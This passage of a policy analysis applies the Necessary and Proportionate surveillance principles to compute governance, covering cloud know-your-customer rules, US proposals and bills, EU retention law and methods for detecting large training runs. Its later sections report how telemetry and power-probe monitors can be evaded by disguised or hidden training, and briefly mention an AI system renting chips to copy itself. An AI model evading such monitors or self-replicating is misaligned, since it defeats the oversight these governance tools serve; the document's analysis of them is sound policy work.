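The state's purpose must be a "predominantly important legal interest". Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis explains that the drafters found the tests that Canadian and American courts use too weak and preferred a 2008 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on police searches of computers, which required evidence of "a concrete threat to an important legally-protected interest". The German court's examples were a person's life, limb or liberty, and public goods on which the state or human existence depends. Stopping an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon would clearly qualify. Enforcing export controls probably would too, since BIS (2026) justifies its rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. However, the drafters share La Rue's worry that governments stretch the term "national security", so a state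 would have to specify the threat.

The state also may not discriminate on grounds such as national origin. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters does not obviously do so, but a rule requiring providers to hand over the login history of every customer with a Chinese passport would.

The necessity principle, which allows only the least harmful means, is stricter than European law. The European Court of Human Rights has held that "necessary" does not mean "indispensable", although it does mean more than "useful" or "desirable". Under the principles, a regulator that could learn what it needed from monthly totals could not justify requesting records of who logged in and when.

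Adequacy is easier to satisfy. According to the legal analysis, a measure must be effective but need not succeed completely. Access Now doubts that the US National Security Agency's phone-records programme met even this standard. In 2012 the agency searched its database for 288 numbers, and only 16 searches led to a referral to the FBI. One in 18 may be a reasonable rate for the searches themselves, but the agency had collected hundreds of millions of records to run them. A compute register would be less useful if users could split a large job among small accounts, but it would probably still have some value.

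### The seven showings

The proportionality principle sets out what officials must prove in a particular case. Under Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text, a state that wants protected information for law enforcement, national security or intelligence must establish at least the following to a judge beforehand:

1. It is highly probable that someone has carried out or will carry out a serious crime or a specific threat to a legitimate aim.
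2. It is highly probable that the information will provide relevant and material evidence of that crime or threat.
3. Officials have exhausted less invasive techniques, or those techniques would be futile.
4. Officials will access only what is relevant and material to the alleged crime or threat.
5. They will not keep any excess information, but will promptly destroy or return it.
6. Only the specified authority will access the information, and it will use it only for the purpose and period that the judge authorised.
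7. The request and the techniques do not undermine the essence of the right to privacy or of fundamental freedoms.

The state has to prove all seven. The text does not quantify "high degree of probability", but the phrase presumably means well over 50%. That standard is much more demanding than the "specific and articulable facts" standard for a court order under the Stored Communications Act.

The judge must be independent of the agency, understand the technology and have enough resources. European law is again less strict. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court called judicial control desirable but accepted control by another sufficiently independent body. The drafters reply that legislators have been too willing to give up rights for security since the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that British ministers were approving warrants for agencies under their own responsibility. They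 also concede that judges refuse very few applications, mainly because nobody at the hearing speaks for the person under surveillance. Queensland, in Australia, addresses this by appointing a lawyer, the Public Interest Monitor, to represent that person's interests.

Officials may act first and seek approval afterwards only when there is an imminent danger to human life. The risk that a suspect will flee or destroy evidence is not enough. An agency that learned a smuggler was about to wipe a server's logs would still need a judge's approval before obtaining them.

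### What changed between the two texts

Necessary and Proportionate's July 2013 text had two tests, and the choice between them depended on what the state wanted the information for. The stricter test had five showings and applied to criminal investigations. It differs from the May 2014 test in several ways:

| | July 2013, strict test | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Criminal investigation | Law enforcement, national security, intelligence |
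| What must be highly probable | A serious crime | A serious crime or a specific threat to a legitimate aim |
| Chance of finding evidence | Evidence "would be obtained" | A high probability of obtaining evidence |
| Less invasive techniques | Exhausted | Exhausted or futile |
| Information accessed | "Reasonably relevant" | Relevant and material |
| Length of use | No limit stated | The period authorised |
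| Essence of rights | Not mentioned | Must remain intact |

The lighter test applied when the state's purpose would not put anyone at risk of criminal prosecution, investigation, discrimination or a violation of human rights. Officials had to show only that they had considered less invasive techniques, that they would limit their access to what was reasonably relevant and destroy or return any excess, and that one specified authority would use the information for one authorised purpose. They did not have to show that a crime or threat was probable.

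The lighter test also seems not to have required a judge. It referred to an "independent, impartial, and competent authority", while the strict test referred to a "judicial authority". The omission of "judicial" looks deliberate, but it conflicts with a separate principle in the same text, which left all decisions about surveillance to a judicial authority.

The May 2014 text has no lighter test. It also drops an instruction to weigh "the benefit sought to be achieved" against the harm to the individual. Decision-makers must now consider how sensitive the information is and how severe the infringement would be, along with "other competing interests".

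The drafters say that none of their changes altered the effect of the principles. This is nearly true for criminal investigations, where some of the changes even help the state, which no longer has to try futile techniques. The claim is much less convincing for other purposes. In 2013, an agency that wanted data for research and had no interest in any individual could have used the lighter test, but the 2014 changes removed it. That changed the outcome for anyone the test covered, although the drafters' best defence is that it would rarely have applied, because almost all official access carries some risk of investigation.

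### Where this leaves a safety regulator

A government might set up an agency to check that AI developers take proper precautions, without suspecting anyone of a crime. The May 2014 text covers this agency because the principles apply to surveillance for "another governmental function". However, the seven showings apply only to law enforcement, national security and intelligence.

If checking compliance with a safety statute counts as "enforcing law", the agency has to make all seven showings. If it does not, the agency still has to satisfy the other principles, including the one that requires a judge to decide on surveillance. It would still have to go to court, but the judge would have no list of showings to require.

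The text supports the strict reading to some extent, because it treats all surveillance as highly intrusive and gives the showings as a minimum. But the drafters could easily have repeated "another governmental function" in the list of purposes, and they did not. Their legal analysis notes that the general compliance branch of Canada's tax authority and its criminal investigators work under very different legal restrictions. The drafters object to the two branches sharing data without proper controls, but not to the difference in restrictions. This suggests that they might accept a lower standard for a regulator that kept its records away from the police, though they never say what that standard would be.

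The July 2013 text would have solved only part of the problem. Neither of its tests clearly covered a regulator that could fine a company or open an inquiry, because such a regulator is not conducting a criminal investigation, but its purpose does put people at risk of investigation. The lighter test would have helped only a regulator that did not intend to use the records against anyone.

### A request about one customer

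Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from an American cloud provider. A former employee gives officials an email suggesting that the company secretly takes orders from a parent in Shenzhen, and public filings show that the two firms share a director. The officials want three months of login times and IP addresses for the account, to see whether people are using it from the parent's offices. These records concern individual employees, so they are probably protected.

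Deliberately evading American export controls can lead to 20 years in prison, so a judge would probably consider this a serious crime. The email and the shared director might together show that the crime is highly probable. Logins from the parent's network would be good evidence, although the judge might ask whether staff could have hidden their location. Officials have already checked the public filings, and questioning the company would warn it, so other techniques are exhausted or futile.

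The remaining showings depend on how officials draft the request. They should ask for one account over a fixed period, leave out project labels and stored data, destroy the records of employees who turn out to be irrelevant to the investigation, and promise not to share anything with the tax or immigration authorities. A request this narrow would probably succeed, but it would fail at the first showing if the officials' only evidence were an odd pattern of payments.

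The July 2013 text would probably lead to the same result, but the state's task would be slightly harder. Read literally, that text required officials to exhaust other available techniques, even if one of them would alert the suspect, and to establish that they would find evidence, not just that they probably would.

### A duty to report every large customer

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to file a monthly report on every customer whose compute use exceeds a threshold, including the names, login times and internet addresses of the people who use the account. Five hundred customers exceed the threshold, and officials believe that about 1% of them, or five, are evading export controls.

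The state could try an ingenious argument. The first showing requires a high probability of a serious crime, but it does not say that officials must know who is committing it. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of being an evader, the chance that at least one of them is comes to

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%.

The argument fails because the other showings all concern a particular crime or threat. Officials may access only what is relevant to that crime or threat, and about 495 of the 500 customers have nothing to do with any crime. Officials must also promptly destroy the excess, which would mean deleting most of the register every month. The probability for any one customer is 1%, which is not high. Officials also need suspicion before they can obtain the report, but the report is supposed to be the source of that suspicion.

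The drafters would reach the same result more quickly, because their legal analysis calls mass surveillance disproportionate "as a matter of simple definition", since it involves no targeting and no reasonable suspicion. A threshold does select customers by size, and 500 customers are far fewer than "practically the entire European population", whose data was at issue in *Digital Rights Ireland*. But renting many chips is not a sign of wrongdoing, and the court there also objected to keeping data on people with no link to serious crime.

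Under the July 2013 text, the outcome would depend on who received the reports. Criminal investigators would fail for the same reasons. A research body studying how much compute the industry used might pass the lighter test if it dropped the login details it did not need.

Supporters of such a duty can answer that inspection is different from investigation. Companies file tax returns and admit food inspectors without being suspected of anything. Courts have shown some sympathy for the distinction. The Seventh Circuit upheld Naperville's smart meters partly because the utility was not trying to prosecute anyone, and the European Court accepted Germany's register of SIM card owners. But agencies can share records for other uses. The legal analysis points out that American agencies used data gathered for national security in drug and tax cases. For the distinction to hold, a regulator would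 need strict legal limits on sharing.

They also answer that the harm may come before any suspicion exists. A developer could train a dangerous model without committing a crime or realising the danger. Requiring a "specific threat" does not help, because the regulator may need the report to find out which training run is the threat. The May 2014 test also gives no extra weight to harms far above its threshold for seriousness. A one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but it is not a "high degree of probability".

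This is a real flaw in applying the seven showings to safety regulation. The drafters wrote them for cases with a suspect or an identifiable plot. But a similar argument could justify collecting almost anything, since there is always some small chance of disaster. Privacy International's *David Anderson QC's new report is an incomplete analysis* makes this point about bulk surveillance. Anderson, a senior barrister, had examined whether British agencies' bulk powers were useful. Caroline Wilson Palow, the group's general counsel, replied that "mere usefulness" was not the legal test and could equally justify random stop and search.

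A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by asking only for large companies' names and total compute, which mostly fall outside the principles.

### Records held in another country

Compute records often involve several countries. In the example above, the customer is in Singapore, the provider is American, the chips might be in Malaysia, and the login records might be on a server in Germany. Under Principle 12, international agreements should ensure that when the laws of more than one state could apply, the standard with "the higher level of protection for individuals" is used.

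American officials can obtain session times and network addresses with a subpoena. If German law required a court order for the same records, the German standard would apply under the principle, even when an American agency was asking an American company. This would conflict with the CLOUD Act, under which American orders reach data stored abroad. In 2014, before that law existed, the drafters argued that "pulling" data from another country without its government's consent violated international law. They wanted states to use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one government formally asks another for evidence.

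When a state seeks another state's help with law enforcement, the principles also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. This could defeat the request about the Singaporean company even if the evidence were excellent, because concealing a Chinese parent company in order to rent chips may break American export law without being a crime in Germany. The requirement would not apply to a safety regulator unless its request counted as law enforcement.

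States also may not use foreign requests "to circumvent domestic legal restrictions". If a government's courts had rejected a register of large customers, it could not ask an ally to compile and share one. The drafters had seen signs that intelligence agencies were getting material about their own citizens from foreign partners in this way. EFF's *Unnecessary and Disproportionate* (2014), which applies the principles to the National Security Agency, supports a UN committee's call for the United States to respect privacy regardless of people's nationality or location. The American government has long denied that its duties under the Covenant extend beyond its territory.

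Treaty requests are often slow. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Inclusion of Women in the Internet And State Surveillance online* (2013) records that a Google representative at an October 2013 workshop called the process broken and wanted it fixed so that governments had no excuse to bypass it. In *Legalizing Intelligence Sharing*, Mund considers cooperation between intelligence agencies necessary for security and proposes a "pragmatic" framework that countries with different privacy standards could accept. Principle 12 is less flexible, because when two countries' standards differ, the stronger one always applies.

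### Objections that the principles are too strict

Sweden's foreign minister, Carl Bildt, had officials compare the principles with Swedish law, and in October 2013 he proposed seven principles of his own for online surveillance. Privacy International's *Sweden’s Foreign Minister declares his support for principles to protect privacy* (2013) matched these to eight of the thirteen, including proportionality and judicial authority. A Swedish official told the Internet Governance Forum workshop that some of the others went beyond Swedish law. Privacy International responded that Bildt should adopt all thirteen. The proportionality principle that Sweden had studied still included the lighter test.

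The United States announced six principles for its signals intelligence in March 2014. Access Now's *U.S. State Department announces six principles to guide signals intelligence* reports that the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House all endorsed them. The six principles called for a "competent external authority" but did not require a judge, and they let intelligence agencies make some operational decisions themselves. Access Now objected that the Necessary and Proportionate principles required a judicial authority, and that agencies had repeatedly misled the court that reviews American surveillance. The second objection is an awkward argument for relying on judges, but it supports the drafters' demand for judges who understand the technology.

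The American and Swedish lists left out the same five principles: due process, user notification, integrity of systems, international cooperation and safeguards against illegitimate access. As a result, neither government accepted the rule that the higher foreign standard should prevail.

At the workshop, a speaker from a European internet providers' association raised a more practical objection. Giving his personal view, he said that the ban on making companies build in surveillance tools was not "really implementable as written". Providers need some technical means of carrying out even a lawful, targeted order. The moderator, whose organisation had helped draft the principles, agreed that the ban was aimed at general and pervasive monitoring, and said that a guide to implementing the principles was coming.

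The drafters generally deny that the principles are too strict. EFF calls them a "minimal universal standard", which is hard to reconcile with the drafters' admission that human rights bodies have not formally endorsed some of their approaches. ARTICLE 19's *Response to the Privacy and Security Inquiry Call for Evidence*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, gives a better answer. It objects to setting an individual right to privacy against a collective right to security, because society also benefits when people can speak, organise and expose corruption without being watched. On this view, a judge who weighed one engineer's login records against national security would leave out most of what privacy protects.

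Others have proposed less demanding standards. *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a British report, offers ten tests, beginning with the rule of law and necessity, for Parliament and the public to apply to future laws on intrusion by the police and intelligence agencies. The seven showings, by contrast, apply to each request. An article in Just Security would apply standards similar to those for intercepting messages only to "the most sensitive types of metadata". That might protect the nurse's months of login times and internet addresses about as strongly as her messages, but leave her total chip-hours under a lighter rule.

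## Could a state make companies keep, collect or build in these records?

The seven showings apply when a state wants to obtain protected information. A state may also want companies to create records they would not otherwise have, or to keep old ones in case officials need them later. Principle 11 prohibits these demands without exception, even when the threat is serious or a judge has approved them.

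Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text sets out four prohibitions. Each seems to conflict with something that governments or researchers have proposed for compute:

| What states should not make companies do | Closest proposal for compute |
|---|---|
| Build surveillance or monitoring capability into their systems | Location checks in exported AI chips |
| Collect or retain particular information purely for state surveillance | Extra logs to show what kind of program a customer is running |
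| Retain or collect data "a priori", meaning in advance | A duty on cloud providers to keep customer records for two years |
| Identify their users | Know-your-customer rules |

The first two prohibitions protect hardware and software vendors as well as service providers, so they cover chip makers such as Nvidia. But the principles as a whole are about communications surveillance. So a state probably does not breach Principle 11 by requiring companies to create records that are not protected information, such as a large company's total chip-hours, however burdensome the requirement is.

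### Monitoring tools in chips

Whether the Chip Security Act would breach the first prohibition depends mainly on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose. Inspections or signed company declarations would not require anything to be built into the chip. A rule that chips must respond to timed signals would make manufacturers add a monitoring capability, in the ordinary sense of the term, unless the chips could already respond to such signals, as the H100 apparently can.

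However, the drafters' stated aim is to protect "communications systems", and a signal that shows only that a data-centre chip is outside China reveals nothing about anyone's communications. A record of the same signal from a graphics card at home would probably be protected information. Manufacturers build in the mechanism before anyone knows where a chip will end up, so the requirement could also affect chips used at home. A state could avoid most of this problem by limiting the requirement to chip models that work only in data-centre servers.

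### Records that companies keep anyway

The word "purely", which appears only in the second prohibition, allows a state to insist on records that a company keeps for its own reasons, such as the chip-hours a cloud provider counts to bill its customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, rely on the same idea when they argue that monitoring customers' total compute does not require "privacy trade-offs", because providers already have the figures.

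The word "purely" does not exempt a requirement to keep records in more detail, or for longer, when only the state wants the extra detail or time. Suppose a provider normally deletes login records after 90 days, and a new law makes it keep them for two years. After the first 90 days, the provider no longer needs the records for its own purposes and keeps them for the remaining 640 days only because officials might ask for them.

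The US proposal of January 2024 on reporting foreign customers' training runs came close to this. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required cloud providers to keep identification records on foreign customers for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. BIS said law enforcement needed this time in case an account came under suspicion. It believed many providers already collected the information, but companies had told it that practice varied and that only email addresses and payment methods were normally required. Some providers would have had to start collecting home addresses and keeping a dated log of every login.

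The same proposal would have made providers describe the tools they use to detect large AI training runs. A provider without such tools would have been under pressure to build them. It might also use them to manage its own hardware, and then the monitoring would no longer be "purely" for the state. A government could also get around the word "purely" by giving a rule a second purpose, such as preventing fraud.

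The third prohibition closes this gap by banning advance retention and collection for any purpose. Read literally, it would even forbid an ordinary tax law that makes companies keep invoices. The drafters' legal analysis, Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19's *Necessary & Proportionate* (2014), suggests a more reasonable reading, in which the ban covers blanket retention for possible investigations but not normal bookkeeping. The analysis objects to "the retention of all customer data" because this treats every communication as potentially criminal and so conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

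A state can stop a suspect's records from disappearing without requiring blanket retention. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order or other legal process, and can renew the request for another 90. This fits the principles better than blanket retention because it starts with a particular customer. The principles would still call for a judge's approval, since they define surveillance to include preserving information.

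### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules come from banking. American banks must verify who their customers are, identify the people who ultimately own or control a company, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim proposed similar rules for companies that provide very large amounts of compute.

Their scheme would initially apply to customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, which they estimate cost $50 million. The provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its owners. It might collect the date of birth, home address and government identification number of key staff and owners. The provider would also ask for a general description of the project, but would not inspect the customer's code or data. It would keep records and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

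Because a customer's total builds up over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company that rented 2,000 H100s used about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a month, so it would trigger the warnings after two and a half months and four months, and would have to complete the checks by the end of the fifth month. The nurse, who used 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in three months, would need about 12,500 years to reach the threshold at that rate.

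Principle 11 forbids states to compel the identification of "users". A shareholder who never logs in is not a user in the normal sense, so some of the checks may fall outside the ban. Checks on the staff who run the account do not. Nor would it help to let customers start anonymously and identify themselves only as they approached the threshold. Necessary and Proportionate's July 2013 text banned compulsory identification only "as a precondition for service provision", which might have left room for such a scheme, but the May 2014 text dropped those words. (The legal analysis, published the same month, still uses them.)

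The revised ban must be narrower than its wording. Read literally, it would stop a judge from ordering a provider to name a suspect, yet the principles let a state obtain the identity of the parties to a communication if it makes the seven showings. The drafters were probably concerned with rules that end anonymity for everyone. Their footnote cites a 2011 report in which La Rue asked states not to adopt real-name registration systems.

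### The American rule that stalled

The January 2024 proposal was much closer to a real-name system than Egan and Heim's scheme is, because its identity checks had no compute threshold. They would have applied to every foreign customer of an American company that rents out processing, storage or similar resources, including customers on free trials. Foreign companies that resold American services would have had to run the same checks.

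The proposal would have covered even the student who rented one chip for an afternoon, if she were German and her provider American. The provider would have had to collect her name, her contact and payment details, and the place from which she planned to use the service. It would also have had to record the internet address, date and time whenever she accessed the account. The proposal conflicts with the bans on compulsory identification and advance retention. Requiring details the provider did not need itself also conflicts with the ban on collecting information purely for surveillance.

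Americans would not have had to prove their identity, but providers would have had to collect the basic details from all new customers to work out which were foreign. BIS asked whether it should require providers to delete the data on Americans afterwards.

The proposal had some safeguards. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Most records would have stayed with the provider, which would have had to limit access to employees who needed it. A provider could also have applied for an exemption if it had a good programme for preventing abuse. None of these safeguards changes the result under Principle 11, which applies to compulsory collection even if the state never looks at the data.

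The proposal also went well beyond AI. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, points out that the proposal's definition of covered services would include proxies and services that look up web addresses. People often use proxies to hide their internet address, so requiring companies to identify proxy customers would threaten anonymous speech much more directly than a rule about renting thousands of chips.

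BIS had asked for comments on an earlier outline in 2021 and received 21 responses. Many supported record-keeping for a wide range of services. Others doubted that identity checks would work, since skilled hackers could evade them, and most worried about the cost to providers. Some warned that foreign customers would move to non-American companies. The privacy comments that BIS summarised were about complying with European and Californian data protection law, and it reported no objection based on anonymity. This suggests that the main concern behind Principle 11 had little influence on the debate at that stage.

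BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI, which supported the reports on training runs and the duties on foreign resellers (White House, 2025). The other, which he signed on 19 January 2021, supports the identity checks. A Federal Register (2026) notice from March still lists it among the orders that address the national emergency over hacking. A future administration could therefore revive the checks without waiting for Congress.

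The idea still has support. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that cloud providers should verify who uses their infrastructure and report this to federal authorities. It notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations proposed such rules. In its rule on remote access, BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, which achieves part of the same aim.

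### The Cloud Security Act

Accounts of the Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546), a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress announced in June 2026, differ on whether it would require identity checks. The evidence strongly suggests that it would only permit reports to the government. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), gives the bill's purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government". The sponsor's press release, the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), says that cloud providers could "voluntarily report" suspected misuse by customers associated with adversaries of the United States.

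His co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, describes the bill differently. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), he says it will require companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users". Ripon Advance's news report *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also says the bill would require know-your-customer rules.

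The likely explanation is an earlier draft by Gottheimer from January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). Ripon Advance's description of the bill closely follows the draft's title. The draft would have made providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, with no compute threshold. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would have had to pass the verification to American intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. That would plainly have breached Principle 11. The draft also suggests that the 2024 rule never took effect, since Congress would otherwise have had little need to order Commerce to require the same checks.

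H.R. 9546 would instead change the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids providers to give customers' communications or records to the government. The Act lists its exceptions for communications and for other records in separate subsections, and the bill refers to both. So a provider could apparently choose to give the government a customer's stored data as well as billing records.

Principle 11 does not prohibit letting providers report voluntarily to Commerce, because this compels nobody. It does conflict with the principles on proportionality and judicial authority, because the state would obtain protected information without any judge considering whether a crime was probable. Providers might also feel less free to stay silent than the word "voluntarily" implies, since some need export licences from Commerce.

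The bill could reach individuals too. The January draft takes its definition of a "specified foreign entity" from American tax law, where the term includes citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who are not American citizens or permanent residents. H.R. 9546 also refers to the tax code, so it probably uses the same definition. If so, a provider could report a Chinese student in Frankfurt whose computing jobs it found suspicious, even if she had rented only one chip.

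The House sent H.R. 9546 to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June. In January, the House passed another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). That bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips directly. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate text covers access by a "foreign person of concern" through a cloud infrastructure service. Even without an express duty to check identities, a provider would need to know who its customers were to tell whether a licence was needed.

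### What European courts allow

EU law is less strict than Principle 11, and it has become more permissive since 2014. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that national laws could not require blanket retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. States could still require targeted retention if objective evidence linked a group of people or a place to serious crime.

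The Court allowed much more in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It accepted blanket retention of some kinds of data, and of all traffic and location data during a serious threat to national security. In a 2024 case about a French system for warning people who share copyrighted files, it held that blanket retention of internet addresses is not necessarily a serious interference with privacy if providers keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can use them to draw precise conclusions about a person's life. On that condition, states may require this retention to fight any crime, not just serious crime.

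| Type of data | What EU law lets a state require | Closest cloud record |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | Blanket retention for a limited time, during a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security | Every customer's session history |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Retention for a limited time to fight serious crime | Session histories of a group with an objective link to the crime |
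| Internet addresses at the source of a connection | Blanket retention for a limited time to fight serious crime, or any crime if providers keep them separate | Addresses that customers log in from |
| Names and other civil identity data | Blanket retention to fight any crime | Customer names and contact details |

These rules are mainly about communications companies, and a provider that rents out chips may not be one. But the 2020 judgment also held that, under the EU's general data protection law, states cannot make hosting companies keep personal data indiscriminately. That law protects individuals, so it would not stop a state from requiring usage totals for corporate customers.

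In a European version of the 2024 American proposal, the duty to keep names and contact details would probably have survived. The duty to log each customer's internet addresses and access times would have been more doubtful, because it tied that data to the customer's identity in one set of records, and the Court required the two to be kept separate. Both duties would fail under Principle 11.

### An exception for large-scale compute?

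The reasons behind Principle 11 apply poorly to the largest users of compute. The drafters wanted individuals to be able to speak anonymously. A company that rents 10,000 chips is not doing that, and it has usually negotiated a contract with the provider's sales staff, who need to know that it can pay. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models at first. They also predicted that most customers would be either far below it or well above it, so few small users would face checks by accident. An exception to Principle 11 for the largest customers would give a regulator much of what it needs while leaving the student and the nurse alone.

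But the principles contain no such exception, and a threshold may come to cover more over time. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure set in 1972 and still in force in 2023, when prices were more than seven times higher. The rule had therefore come to cover much smaller sums in real terms. Something similar could happen faster in AI. Egan and Heim reported that the compute used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would become between 32 and about 1,000 times bigger in five years, and a fixed threshold would cover many ordinary projects. They propose reviewing the threshold regularly, but also expect that more efficient algorithms might be a reason to lower it.

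The scheme's purpose could also grow. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage and call their scheme a "flexible foundation" for later rules on AI safety. They also note that identity checks could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself. This is a serious reason for checks, but it would also be a reason to check small customers, because a system trying to copy itself might begin with a few chips.

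The drafters also object that tools built for the state make everyone less secure. EFF and ARTICLE 19 compare requiring such tools to requiring people to leave their doors unlocked in case the police need to search. Experience with phone networks supports this objection. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to more than 100 people, including the prime minister, by using software in Vodafone's Greek network that was designed for lawful wiretaps. In 2024, American newspapers reported that Chinese hackers had got into systems that US phone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

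This evidence is weaker against compute records, because the systems it describes gave access to conversations. A hacker would get much less from a chip that only signs a random number to show roughly where it is. A mechanism that could also read a customer's data or switch off the chip would be far more dangerous. Identity records carry a different risk, because a file listing the home addresses and identification numbers of the people behind the largest AI projects would be valuable to a foreign spy.

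The case for an exception is stronger for identity checks on large corporate customers than for monitoring tools built into hardware. A legislature can set an expiry date for a reporting duty and order companies to delete the records, but repealing a law does not remove monitoring tools from chips already sold.

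## Would reporting only a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem?

A state could leave compute usage records with the company and ask only for a conclusion drawn from them, such as "no customer trained a model above the threshold this month". Sastry and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024. They warned that monitoring almost any computing could reveal something private, because people now use computers in most parts of their lives. But they hoped that new technology would let a regulator learn only whether a computation had complied with the rules. The answer might be a single bit, meaning yes or no. They compared this with the "information barriers" of nuclear arms control, which let inspectors confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without seeing its other details.

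Sastry and colleagues did not know whether the technology would prove feasible and secure. Researchers have since built and tested parts of it, using three main methods:

| Method | What examines the work | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The provider's software, using bills and hardware counters | The names of flagged customers |
| Signed statement | A protected part of the chip | The answer, the chip's identity, the time and the program that produced the answer |
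| Cryptographic proof | The developer's own computers | The claim, the proof and a code that stands for the hidden data |

### Classifying a customer's work

Heim and colleagues set out how a cloud provider could tell which customers are training large models:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that are big enough to train an advanced model.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on them and records the hardware data that each type of job produces.
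3. It uses these data to set cut-offs or to train a classifier, which is software that learns to sort jobs by type.
4. It asks customers who rent such a set-up what they are doing, compares their answers with the classifier's results, and investigates unclear cases.

The provider can estimate the size of the job from the bill. In 2024 the best evidence came from research classifiers that were about 95% accurate. Heim and colleagues cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers reported their mistakes to a regulator.

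Accuracy has improved since then. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second, such as power use, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. They also wrote programs that disguised training, for example by mixing small updates to a model into long periods of running it. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises that were new to the classifier and designed around its inner workings.

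Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the readings do not expose a customer's code, data or model. This reasoning relies on the distinction between content and metadata, which the drafters of the principles rejected. A better defence is that most hardware readings are not anyone's communications.

A company that owns its chips could also fake the readings, since it controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip. From five seconds of current measurements, they could distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The method requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. It may also collect more information than it needs. They cite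 other research that used physical signals to recover models' weights and even users' text. Nobody seems to have done this with recordings from their probe, but an inspector who kept the recordings would have far more information than a yes-or-no answer contains.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check a company's own declaration. The monitor learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. On one chip, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A dishonest company could also train a model while inspectors were recording its permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the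 monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### False alarms among 10,000 customers

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 12 of whom trained a model above the threshold last month. Its classifier catches all 12 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The number of innocent customers it flags is

(10,000 − 12) × 0.01 ≈ 100.

The regulator would receive about 112 names, and only 11% of them would be correct. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, the list would include about 306 innocent customers, and only 4% of the names would be correct. Their figure is only a rough guide because it is for short samples of work, not whole customers. If the 1% rate applied independently each month, the provider would wrongly flag about 1,130 customers at least once in a year.

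The nurse who rents one chip in the evenings could be among them. A false "yes" might put her under investigation, and under the principles, that risk is a sign of serious infringement. Officials could not use the flag alone to obtain her full records, since an 11% chance is not a "high degree of probability".

The provider could avoid most of these errors by looking at its bills first. Suppose only 50 customers rented enough chips to reach the threshold, including the 12 who did. If the provider ran the classifier on those 50 alone, it would wrongly flag

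(50 − 12) × 0.01 ≈ 0.4

customers a month, and about 97% of the names would be correct. The software would never examine the nurse's work. A correct flag would still show only that a customer had trained a large model, which is not a crime. The bill check would also miss someone who had split a job among many small accounts.

### A signed statement from the chip

Some processors have a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, an outsider can check signed evidence that ties an enclave's output to the code that produced it. Nvidia's H100 already has an enclave. A regulator could use one as follows:

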